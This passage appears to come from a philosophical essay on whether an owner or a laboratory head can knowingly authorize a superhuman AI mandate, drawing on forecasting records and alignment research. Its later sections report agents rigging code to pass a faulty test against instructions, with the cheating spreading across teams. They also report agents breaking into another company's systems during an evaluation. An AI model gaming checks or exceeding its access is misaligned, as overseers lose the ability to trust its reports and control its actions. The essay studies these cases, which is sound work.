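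A staged approach to the laboratory head's mandate is now under discussion. Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for laws that would include a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI. He rejects a pause. Instead, he proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it in their own AI research, according to Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. Anthropic itself will wait 14 days, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this period could grow over time.

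The critics mostly object that this is too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and says the driver should stop the car rather than slow down slightly. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

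Amodei presents the wait as a way to keep AI progress from accelerating out of control, not as a way to make anyone's authorization valid. But it could also help the laboratory head appreciate what he is authorizing. In 60 days his staff could test the new model and look for unexpected behavior before he decided whether to let it work on the next one. He still wouldn't know what the next model would be like, but he would be authorizing one round of research at a time.

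### Whether the owner can appreciate the limits

If limits make it possible to appreciate a mandate, the principal has to appreciate the limits too. This is easiest when somebody can enforce them without understanding the system's plans. Suppose the owner puts $100,000 in a separate account and gives the system no other access to money or credit. Once the money is gone, the bank will refuse any further payment, whatever it is for. She can appreciate this limit as well as she can appreciate the limit on an ordinary bank card.

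Limits that require interpretation are harder. If the contract forbids the system from changing the firm's character, someone has to decide whether a new pricing scheme would do that. The answer may depend on effects that only the system can foresee.

Even the 5% cap doesn't limit the firm's losses, because it applies only to spending. The system could spend nothing and still drive away the customer who provides half of the firm's revenue. To be sure of losing no more than $100,000, the owner would have to keep the system away from the rest of the business, perhaps by setting up a separate company with its own name and customers. Investors have long relied on this sort of protection. Someone who buys shares in a mining company may know nothing about mining, but she normally can't lose more than she paid. However, a system confined in this way can't do much for the owner's main business.

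People can also misjudge what a limit will achieve. When Gould and Bostock added a 60-day wait after every new AI model to a recent model of AI progress, it delayed superintelligence by only 126 days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays were this short because a company can continue its research with its previous model, which is only slightly worse. Someone who expects many new models may assume that a 60-day wait after each one would add up to a major delay. The laboratory head could therefore understand the rule perfectly and still badly misjudge how much time it would give him.

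Limits may also weaken over time, even if the system never tries to escape them. Rost describes three ways an AI system's role in government could expand, and each has a counterpart in the firm. The owner may be so pleased with the system's purchasing that she lets it handle pricing too. A supplier may go bankrupt, forcing the system to exceed its budget to keep the firm open, and she approves the spending afterwards. Or its responsibility for marketing may turn out to include decisions about what the firm sells. She could have a good reason every time and still end up with something close to the uncapped mandate, without ever deciding to grant it.

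### Withdrawing after years of dependence

The right to withdraw makes a mandate easier to appreciate, because the owner doesn't have to foresee the fourth year if she can reconsider in the third. But that right is useful only while she can manage without the system. Tomašev and colleagues want users to be able to withdraw consent at any time, though they allow for exit penalties, and she might lose much more by withdrawing than a contractual penalty.

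Suppose that in the first month it would cost her $5,000 to go back to running the firm herself. Three years later, the two people who understood pricing have left, the suppliers are used to dealing with the system, and nobody can operate the software it has written. Going back would now take eight months and cost $600,000. If the cap is still $100,000, she could lose up to $700,000 when things go wrong and she has to take over again, compared with $105,000 at the start. By the same rough rule as before, the acceptable chance that she has misjudged her interests falls from 1.9% to 0.3%, although the wording of the mandate hasn't changed.

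Her own skills may decline as well. Tomašev and colleagues worry about people who can still delegate a task but have lost the ability to judge the result. Losing that ability would make withdrawal harder for the owner and the system's record less useful to her. It would be a small example of what some researchers call gradual disempowerment, in which people lose control step by step as AI takes over what they used to do.

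Rost gives the Roman dictatorship as an example of a temporary power that did end on time. In an emergency, the Senate could appoint a dictator with full authority for at most six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, resolved a military crisis in sixteen days and immediately resigned. Rost thinks the institution worked partly because the dictator wasn't vastly more capable than everyone else, and because other Romans could punish him for staying on. An aligned system would presumably resign just as readily if its owner asked, but she might not be able to ask, since nobody else could do its work.

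Dependence doesn't necessarily prevent her from appreciating the mandate. She can appreciate that leaving has become very hard, just as she could appreciate at the start that the five-year mandate had no exit. But what she appreciated in the first month is no longer true in the thirty-sixth, so an automatic renewal would rest on an outdated understanding of her situation. At each renewal, an assessor would have to ask her again what it would take to leave.

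She could also make sure she can stop using the system. Tomašev and colleagues suggest occasionally giving people tasks that an AI would do more efficiently, so they keep their skills. The owner could run the firm without the system for one week every quarter. She would lose some money each time, but she would find out what she can no longer do and could hire or train someone before the gap became too large. The laboratory head would find this harder. After a few rounds of research led by the system, his staff might need far more than a week to understand the current model, let alone improve it.

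## Why a superhuman system may defeat anyone's foresight

Caps, short terms and practice weeks help a principal who can't see far ahead, though someone who could see far enough might not need them. Step 3 of the argument is that when the system is superhuman, nobody, however clever or well informed, can grasp the mandate's downstream effects on the principal. The natural reason to believe this is that the system is smarter than we are, but it isn't clear how much follows from that.

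### Predicting the moves and predicting the result

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) argues, with a short proof, that nobody can "precisely and consistently predict" which actions a smarter system will take, even if they know its goals.

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. Then that person could make the same decisions.
3. So the person would be as smart as the superintelligence.
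4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

Strictly, this argument only rules out predicting the system correctly every time. A beginner at chess can predict that a champion who can checkmate on the next move will do so. People can also use what the system says about its own plans. If the owner of the firm asks the system what it will order on Monday and it tells her, she can predict Monday's orders without being nearly as capable. Yampolskiy accepts that people may still predict a system's actions better than chance, and its overall results with some statistical confidence.

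The developers of the chess computer Deep Blue didn't know which moves it would choose, but they knew it would try to win. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point about Stockfish 17, a current chess program. We can't predict its moves, but we can easily predict that it will beat us. The page extends this to AI that acts in the real world, arguing that as a system gets smarter, its actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that it will reach the outcome it is aiming for.

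A woman who bets her car on Stockfish against the local champion can appreciate the bet without knowing what moves Stockfish will play. This is a good reason to think the owner doesn't have to foresee the system's steps.

But a chess player doesn't mind what happens to the pieces. Suppose each of Stockfish's pieces stands for something the woman owns, and she loses whatever the champion captures. The pawns are her furniture, a rook is her car and the queen is her house. She can still be sure Stockfish will win, but she has no idea what she will have left, because a strong player will give up a queen to win the game. Similarly, the owner could be right that her system will make the firm profitable and still have no idea what will happen to the workshop, the foreman or her reputation in the town.

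Intent alignment helps, since a system that is trying to do what the owner wants will try to spare the things she cares about. The philosopher Nick Bostrom goes further in a comment that Yampolskiy quotes, suggesting that we may be able to predict what a superintelligence will do by working out what its creators value, because it could make the world conform to its values and they can influence what those values are. On this view, the owner is unusually well placed to predict what her firm will become, because she knows what she wants. But she wants a profitable firm that she can be proud of, and thousands of very different firms would qualify. Which one she gets depends on what is possible, and the system knows far more about that than she does.

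The prediction also depends on the opponent. Nobody can predict which side will win when Stockfish plays itself. If the owner's main rival uses an equally capable system, she can't assume that hers will win.

Unpredictable moves therefore don't establish step 3 by themselves. Yampolskiy mentions Israeli and Goldenfeld's finding that some physical processes are predictable at a coarse level even though their details can be worked out only by simulating each step. A firm may be similar. Its owner could then still foresee her future in outline, though the outline might omit what matters most to her.

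### Options outside human concepts

Even the most surprising chess move is one of the legal moves, which a beginner could list, but nobody can list everything a firm might do. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment that Yampolskiy quotes, calls a system strongly cognitively uncontainable if it can win with options that people couldn't invent and wouldn't understand even after glimpsing them.

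One argument that such options exist comes from history. People in the tenth century couldn't have prepared for what people in the twentieth could do, and our own picture of the world may also be incomplete. The argument is weaker for subjects we know thoroughly. For example, no amount of intelligence will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemistry. So the owner can probably foresee the limits of what the system can do with two delivery vans, but she should be less confident about what it can do with her customers' psychology.

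No one can give a direct example of an option that no human could think of. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, instead presents seven imagined memoirs by humans who serve ants and do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts. Conitzer asks whether people could sensibly instruct a superintelligent AI, not whether they could validly authorize one. But the ants are principals of a kind, and most of the memoirs center on something the ants can't grasp.

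In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. They never study disease, so when the ants start dying in large numbers, the humans don't know what to do. The ants have lost most of the benefit of having humans, because the humans do only the jobs that ants understand.

The second memoir gives the humans more freedom. They get their satisfaction from killing anteaters near an ant colony, so they cover much of the land with anteater farms, drop the animals next to the ants and spear them. Some of the anteaters eat many ants first. Conitzer contrasts this with the familiar story of an AI that turns everything into paperclips, where people can at least blame themselves for missing an obvious danger. The ants could never have predicted the farms, and nobody could explain the farms to them afterwards. These humans are badly aligned, so the assumption of intent alignment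 excludes this particular disaster. But the ants would understand no more about a farm that did them good, so misalignment isn't what makes the farms incomprehensible.

Three memoirs concern a fungus that infects ants. In one, the humans have learned enough medicine in their spare time to identify it, but they still do only their old jobs for the ants, and the colonies collapse. In another, the humans are allowed only to pass on information. They tell the ants where food and predators are, though not always in time, but they can't explain infectious disease at all. In the third, they are allowed to act on what they know, but only in ways an ant would recognize. They lead infected ants away from the colony but can't use an antifungal, so many colonies die anyway. An owner who approves only the steps she recognizes may suffer similar losses. If her firm is threatened by something she has no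 concept of, the remedy may be equally foreign to her.

In the sixth memoir, the humans use Mars and many other planets to keep the ants safe, but the Ant Hill is sacred and nobody may alter it. The ants never learn what a planet is. Conitzer wonders whether they might have liked to live on other planets, even in slightly different hills. A principal who protects everything she can name could likewise keep herself from having things she would have wanted.

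The last memoir is the most troubling for the owner. In it, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that they would like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because an ant that could understand the options would no longer be much like an ant. If the council instead maximized the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own theory of what is good for them.

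Intent alignment assumes that the principal wants something, but she may have no preference about options she can't conceive of. A perfectly loyal system would then have to choose a preference on her behalf, and she couldn't have foreseen that choice from what she already wanted.

### How large the gap is

The analogy may be exaggerated. Conitzer suggests that many alignment researchers have a more modest system in mind, even when they talk about AI that surpasses us at everything. The system they imagine might understand every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study. People could then still contribute usefully to decisions, with a lot of effort and help.

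Conitzer finds this hard to believe, because humans appeared so recently that they are unlikely to be near the limit of possible intelligence, and because physicists still have little intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after a century. Conitzer finds it more realistic that an AI would be far ahead of us in some respects, such as speed or engineering, and behind in others.

A superhuman system could be slightly better than the best human manager, or as far beyond us as we are beyond ants. If it were only slightly better, the owner could foresee about as much as she could with an excellent human manager, so step 3 is false for the weakest superhuman systems. *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI*, an essay on the forum GreaterWrong, argues that an AI's actions get steadily harder to predict as its intelligence grows, and eventually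 become impossible to predict. If so, a defender of the argument has to say how far ahead of us a system must be before step 3 applies, which the word "superhuman" doesn't specify.

### Mandates that add up

A mandate with nothing strange in it can also surprise its principal. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Pay for labor makes up about 60% of US output, and consumer spending about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does most of this work, people lose leverage they may never have noticed having. No AI has to seek power for this to happen. Kulveit and colleagues say that society can drift away from what people want even while each AI follows its own instructions.

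Suppose a region has 1,000 firms, each paying $1 million a year in wages. A superhuman system would let a firm cut its wage bill in half, for a fee of $250,000 paid to a supplier outside the region. The dismissed workers, who used to spend 60% of their pay evenly across the 1,000 firms, find no other jobs. For simplicity, each dollar of lost sales counts as a dollar of lost profit. The table shows how an owner's yearly profit would change.

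| | The other 999 owners refuse | The other 999 owners sign |
|---|---|---|
| She signs | Up $249,700 | Down $50,000 |
| She refuses | No change | Down $299,700 |

Each owner does better by signing, whatever the others do, but they are all worse off if they all sign. This happens even though every system does exactly what its owner wanted. An owner who studied only her own mandate would have expected to lose $300 in sales, but she actually loses $300,000.

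The damage may extend beyond profits. If the government gets most of its revenue from AI companies, it has less need to please people like her, as is the case with governments funded by oil. She could vote for state payments to replace the lost wages, but people would then depend on the state while having less to offer it. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder version in which she is richer than ever but has less and less say in what happens.

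Most of this isn't an effect of *her* mandate, since in the example she would lose almost $300,000 in sales even if she refused. But that doesn't help her much, because she needs to know what signing will do for her. It could bring her a large gain or a loss, depending on 999 decisions that aren't hers.

A better reply to the claim that accumulation defeats foresight is that Kulveit and colleagues foresaw the accumulation. They warn that it could cause kinds of harm that people can't easily recognize in advance, but they describe the general course of events clearly enough for the owner to read about it before she signs. They could also be wrong. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), having little influence is different from having no realistic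 way to regain it. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules.

Small steps can add up for a single principal too, even if the system only gives advice. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives the example of someone who starts using an assistant for driving directions. It is usually right, so he stops checking, and a year later he can't find the way himself. Oberman models the share of a person's behavior that follows the advice, *ε*, as

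*ε*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *δ*)*ε*ₜ + *η*(1 − *ε*ₜ),

where *η* is how strongly each piece of advice builds reliance and *δ* is how fast reliance fades. Suppose the owner consults a system weekly, starting from no reliance at all, with *η* = 0.05 and *δ* = 0.02. After 12 weeks, 42% of her decisions follow the advice, and after a year 70% do. Her reliance never rises by more than five percentage points in a week, so she could look back every Friday and see nothing worth worrying about.

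Oberman is most concerned with an advisor that seeks approval. In one worked example, lengthening a session from fifteen rounds to sixteen changes such an advisor's best strategy from never building up reliance to building it up. An aligned system wouldn't be motivated by approval, though good advice could still build reliance. The model leaves out people who use advice to form their own plans, so the danger to an owner who argues back is probably smaller than the model implies.

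### Opacity and incomprehensibility

Rost distinguishes two problems that can keep anyone from seeing what a system will do or why. The first is opacity, where we lack the means to read the system's reasoning, so better tools might help. The second is incomprehensibility, where we could read all of the reasoning and still not follow it.

American courts have used COMPAS, a simple statistical model, to estimate whether offenders will commit further crimes. It was opaque to judges because its developer claimed it as a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use it in sentencing if they were warned about its limitations. Anyone who knew some statistics could presumably have understood the program if the company had published it. Similarly, a 200-page judgment may be difficult, but diligent readers can follow it because they and the judge have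 the same sort of mind.

Rost expects a system far more capable than humans to be incomprehensible, because its advantage would come from thinking in ways that people can't. It would lose that advantage if it had to reason in ways we could follow. But Rost concedes that the verdict on AI government changes considerably if the problem turns out to be opacity. The owner's situation would change too, because step 3 may be true this year but false in ten years, which gives her a good reason to wait.

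It is hard to tell whether a superhuman system uses ideas that no human could have or ideas that humans could learn but have never named. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for human ideas, such as control of the center, inside a neural network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected these ideas with up to 85% accuracy in the network's early layers, but with only 50 to 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength. The deeper layers may contain either kind of idea.

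Rost's distinction doesn't fit one intermediate case very well. A patient mathematician could probably follow any single step in the 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude produced. But the whole proof is nearly beyond us, because reading it at ten seconds a line would take about sixteen years of eight-hour days.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved that some of this difficulty is unavoidable. Roughly, their inequality is

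prediction error + length of a complete explanation ≥ complexity of the environment,

if one ignores some small terms. The error is a standard measure of how badly the AI predicts the right outputs. A complete explanation is one from which someone could calculate everything the AI would do. The complexity is the average length of the shortest program that produces the right output from a given input. In a complex environment, therefore, an AI that performs well can't have a complete explanation that is also short, and people can't read and remember a very long one.

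This result is less of a problem for the owner than it sounds. It applies to existing AI, and there is presumably no short and complete explanation of a human manager either. Suzuki and Wang conclude that people should stop asking for completely faithful explanations and ask about the parts that matter for their purposes. The owner only wants to know what will happen to her.

### Whether the system could explain the consequences

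An aligned system would presumably help her understand if she asked. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose having AI models teach people the models' own superhuman knowledge. The model would work out what a person already knows and introduce ideas just beyond that, one at a time. They acknowledge that this requires a cooperative model and may miss important behavior, which makes it less suited to high-stakes safety work. An intent-aligned system would cooperate, but its explanations could still leave out something that matters to her.

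Some evidence suggests that this kind of teaching works. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a system that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. Four grandmasters tried puzzles that used these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. So at least some of AlphaZero's concepts were opaque, but people could still learn them.

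But four players is a tiny sample, and they were among the people best able to learn. Schut and colleagues had also discarded 97.6% of the candidate concepts beforehand because they failed a test of whether another neural network could learn them. Many of those may have been meaningless, but some may have been too hard to teach. According to *The Industrialization of Research* (2026), even the strongest grandmasters can't always say why an engine prefers one move to another.

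The owner has to understand what a decision would do to her, so she may not need to learn what the grandmasters learned, which was why a move was good. A patient can appreciate that a drug will probably make her sleepy without knowing any pharmacology. Even Conitzer's ants could learn from humans where the predators were, though they would never have understood the humans' reasons. If the system tells the owner that the workshop will close in the fourth year, that the foreman will take it badly and that she will be about $3 million richer, she can understand all of it even if she can't follow the system's reasoning.

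This would give her an adviser who can tell her what to expect, something like the doctor she has lacked until now. It would help on the acknowledgement reading, because she would have more facts to accept, and on the anticipation reading, because she could foresee more. It would not help where she has no concept of the consequence itself. The system could offer comparisons, but any she understood might leave out exactly what was new.

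She might also think she had understood when she hadn't. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) warns that a fluent explanation can sound persuasive without being valid. An assessor could guard against this by using the chess experiment's method. Before and after the system explains how it runs the firm, the assessor could describe some decisions from past months that the owner hasn't heard about and ask her to predict how each one affected her. If her predictions don't improve, the explanation hasn't taught her much, even if it reassured her.

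How far an explanation can restore appreciation therefore depends on the gap between the system's abilities and ours. If the system is only somewhat better than the best human managers, it could probably explain most of the consequences of its decisions in an afternoon. If it is as far ahead as Conitzer's more modest researchers imagine, any one decision might take years to understand fully, but the owner could learn the main effects on her own life and take the reasons on trust. If the gap is like the one between humans and ants, she could still learn about the consequences that fit her concepts, but she could not know how much she was missing, and the system might be unable to tell her.

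The laboratory head's system may not know the consequences either. Yampolskiy cites Vinge's principle, named after the writer Vernor Vinge, that an agent can't accurately predict all the decisions of a more intelligent one. An agent that designs a smarter agent therefore has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the new agent will do. If the successor is smarter than both the laboratory head and his system, this applies to both of them. Conitzer similarly expects an AI that can build a superintelligent one to know about as little as we do about how things will look to its creation. The system could tell the laboratory head what it was aiming for and how the new model had done in tests, but it might not know what the model would do to his life in five years.

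## What developers and experts have foreseen so far

In early 2025, sixteen experienced programmers predicted how much time AI tools would save them. The tools slowed them down, but even after finishing the work, the programmers believed they had saved time. This is probably the closest anyone has come to measuring the kind of foresight that people lack according to step 3, because the programmers were predicting an effect on their own work. We have theoretical reasons to expect that people can't foresee what a superhuman system will do to them, but we can't learn from theory how well they foresee the effects of the systems they already have.

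### Programmers' forecasts of their own speed

Becker, Rush and colleagues ran the trial at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The programmers worked on large, mature open-source projects that they had contributed to for an average of five years. They listed real tasks that their projects needed and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task. They completed 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor and the Claude models of the time.

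The table applies the average results to a task that would take two hours without AI.

| | Effect of AI on time | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less | 91 |
| Programmers' belief afterwards | 20% less | 96 |
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less | 73 |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 38% less | 74 |
| Measured result | 19% more | 143 |

The confidence interval for the measured slowdown runs from 2% to 39% more time, so the slowdown may have been small. But even a small slowdown is far from what anyone predicted. The outside experts made the least accurate predictions, although they knew the trial's design and Becker and colleagues paid them more for better guesses.

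The programmers were good at predicting which tasks would take longer, but they misjudged how the AI tool would affect their work. The correlation between their forecasts and the actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The owner of the firm could likewise know her business well and still misjudge how a system would affect it.

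A missed forecast doesn't prove the programmers couldn't have made a better one, since people can have an ability without using it. They could have timed themselves and compared the results, which is more or less what the trial did for them. The owner could do something similar over a series of short mandates, but under the five-year mandate she would learn the answer too late to use it.

The tools were also far from superhuman, and their weaknesses caused some of the problems. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its work. A much better system would presumably waste less of their time. But it should worry the owner that the programmers couldn't tell, even after weeks of use, whether the tool was helping, because she would have to judge a far more complicated effect on her firm.

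METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI now cut the time per task by 18% for the original programmers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include a slowdown of up to 9%. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI, so the experiment probably missed the tasks on which AI would have helped most.

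METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than these estimates. If so, a forecast of a 20% speedup was badly wrong in the spring of 2025 and may have been too low by the winter. Someone who signs a five-year mandate has to allow for several such changes.

The programmers in the second experiment did have some idea where AI would help. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used METR's data to estimate a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on the tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

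Slight evidence also suggests that people can learn to judge these effects better. For a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had improved their work. The median answer was that it made them three times as fast, but their estimates of the increase in value they produced were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the work of two, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

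METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR tentatively suggests that the staff knew about the earlier trial and adjusted their answers. If that is right, the sixteen programmers may have lacked feedback rather than ability. But the staff may also have overcorrected, or AI may help less with their work.

Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers that coding agents have more than doubled how much Anthropic's researchers get done, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. The head of the laboratory may therefore be unsure how much his present systems have sped up his own staff, and it is harder still to predict what their successor will do.

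### Experts' forecasts of AI progress

People who specialize in forecasting have a better record than the sixteen programmers, but by less than one might hope. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the institute's 2022 tournament, which had 169 participants. Some were experts in subjects such as AI and climate change, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers.

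The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI. On four tests of AI ability, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and the superforecasters 9.7%. For example, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which the experts had thought 8.6% likely and the superforecasters 2.3%.

Giving a low probability to one event that then happens isn't necessarily a mistake, but doing so four times is harder to excuse. If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would put the chance of all four at about 1 in 32,000, and the experts' figures would put it at about 1 in 500. They were not independent, though, because one general advance in AI could produce all four. The forecasters seem to have made a single large mistake about the speed of progress, which is less damning than four separate ones.

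The forecasters also made poor predictions about subjects other than AI. The experts' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Across all the questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Part of the difficulty of predicting AI is therefore common to all forecasting, and people don't conclude from the error about hydrogen prices that an energy company can't validly sign a contract.

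The owner could improve her chances by asking several advisers and taking the median of their answers. In the tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Finding an adviser for the distant future would be harder. Forecasters who did well on the short-term questions did not consistently hold any particular view about long-term risks, so their record was little help in deciding whose view to trust.

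Forecasts made one year ahead have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Most of them were fairly junior, and many expected AI to overtake human workers soon. The table shows their median forecasts.

| | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research tasks (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
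| Very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The first two forecasts were almost exactly right, even though the mathematics score rose about twentyfold from the figure in the table. Some respondents may have known that it had already jumped to 24% with OpenAI's o3 model. Still, the accuracy of these forecasts counts against any claim that AI is simply unpredictable.

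The respondents did worse on what AI would do outside the tests. They expected about half the revenue the three companies earned and far more public concern than there was. OpenAI also raised, from medium to high, its rating of the risk that its models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the respondents had given that only a 30% chance.

Step 3 is about effects on a person's life, so the forecasts of revenue and public concern are more relevant to it than the forecasts of test scores. A business owner who knew exactly how well next year's system would repair software still wouldn't know how it would affect her sales. Epoch AI suggests that respondents did worse on the revenue and public concern questions partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. Better data might improve people's foresight, at least while AI's effects follow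 some trend.

Experts have sometimes foreseen a kind of event but not its date. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These mathematical problems include the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved about a year after the paper came out.

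The forecast wasn't wrong, since the experts had called the event more likely than not. But spreading their 60% evenly over fifteen years would give it only about a 4% chance in any one year. The timing would matter a great deal to a principal. An owner who expects her trade to disappear by 2040 can plan to retire first, but she won't have time to if it disappears next winter.

Some forecasters have instead overestimated the speed of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described how AI might progress over the next few years. Its creators reported in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. Then in November the AI Futures Project published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

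It can even be unclear whether a forecast has failed. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits predictions its author made in January. By early March, her forecast of the length of software tasks AI could complete already looked too cautious. She later decided that AI had also refuted her prediction that it couldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal, but a closer look showed that this was ambiguous.

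The annual State of AI Report grades every prediction it makes. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. The 48% success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how bold the predictions were. Someone who predicted each year that the best model would be better than last year's would have been right every time. But a complete scorecard preserves the correct predictions, which people otherwise tend to forget.

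### Cheating that spreads between agents

Before the head of the laboratory lets a system direct his research, he will presumably test it, perhaps by running one copy on a hundred problems and checking how often it breaks the rules. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides evidence that such a test could badly mislead him if many copies will later work together.

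Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. Vaid instructed them not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents could honestly report the fault or submit correct code that failed, or they could cheat by writing code that passed the faulty test. Across 17 experiments with 20,111 agents in total, Vaid varied what the agents could see of one another's work.

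Only 7% of the agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, they could open a record showing which of their teammates' submissions had been accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. If the laboratory head tested such agents only separately, he would greatly underestimate how many would cheat in teams where they all saw an accepted cheat.

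Catching the cheats only partly stopped other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked fairly well when the record didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted, with 20% of agents cheating. When the record showed that it had been accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning.

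Small details of the instructions also had large effects. Among agents who hadn't seen anyone else's work, 30 of 68 cheated when the instructions included a sentence stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without it. Someone reading the instructions beforehand could easily have thought that sentence was harmless.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each network containing one agent planted to cheat in every round. The share of the other agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Yet when the networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In another experiment, agents who had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. So even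 testing a whole group may not reveal what it will do next.

The study has several limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. About 80% of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The agents that cheated broke an explicit rule, so they weren't doing what their principal wanted. A team of aligned agents shouldn't do that, though its members might still copy one another's honest mistakes.

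Vaid's results also count against step 3 in one respect, because Vaid had predicted from research on human conformity that agents would be more likely to copy a cheat if the record showed that it had been accepted. The laboratory head could make the same prediction and test the agents in teams. This approach would fail only if the agents influenced one another in a way unlike anything he had thought to test.

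### What developers know about their own models

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation, which OpenAI had not intended. Surprises like this get far more attention than expectations that prove correct, so they can seem more typical than they are. Suppose developers give out 1,000 mandates and 20 of them lead to a surprise. If journalists report half of the surprises and 1% of the mandates that go as planned, readers will see about ten stories of each kind. They might conclude that developers are wrong half the time, when developers are wrong 2% of the time.

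A developer's own assessment of its models is better evidence, especially if outsiders have checked it. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment was low. In October, METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or training.

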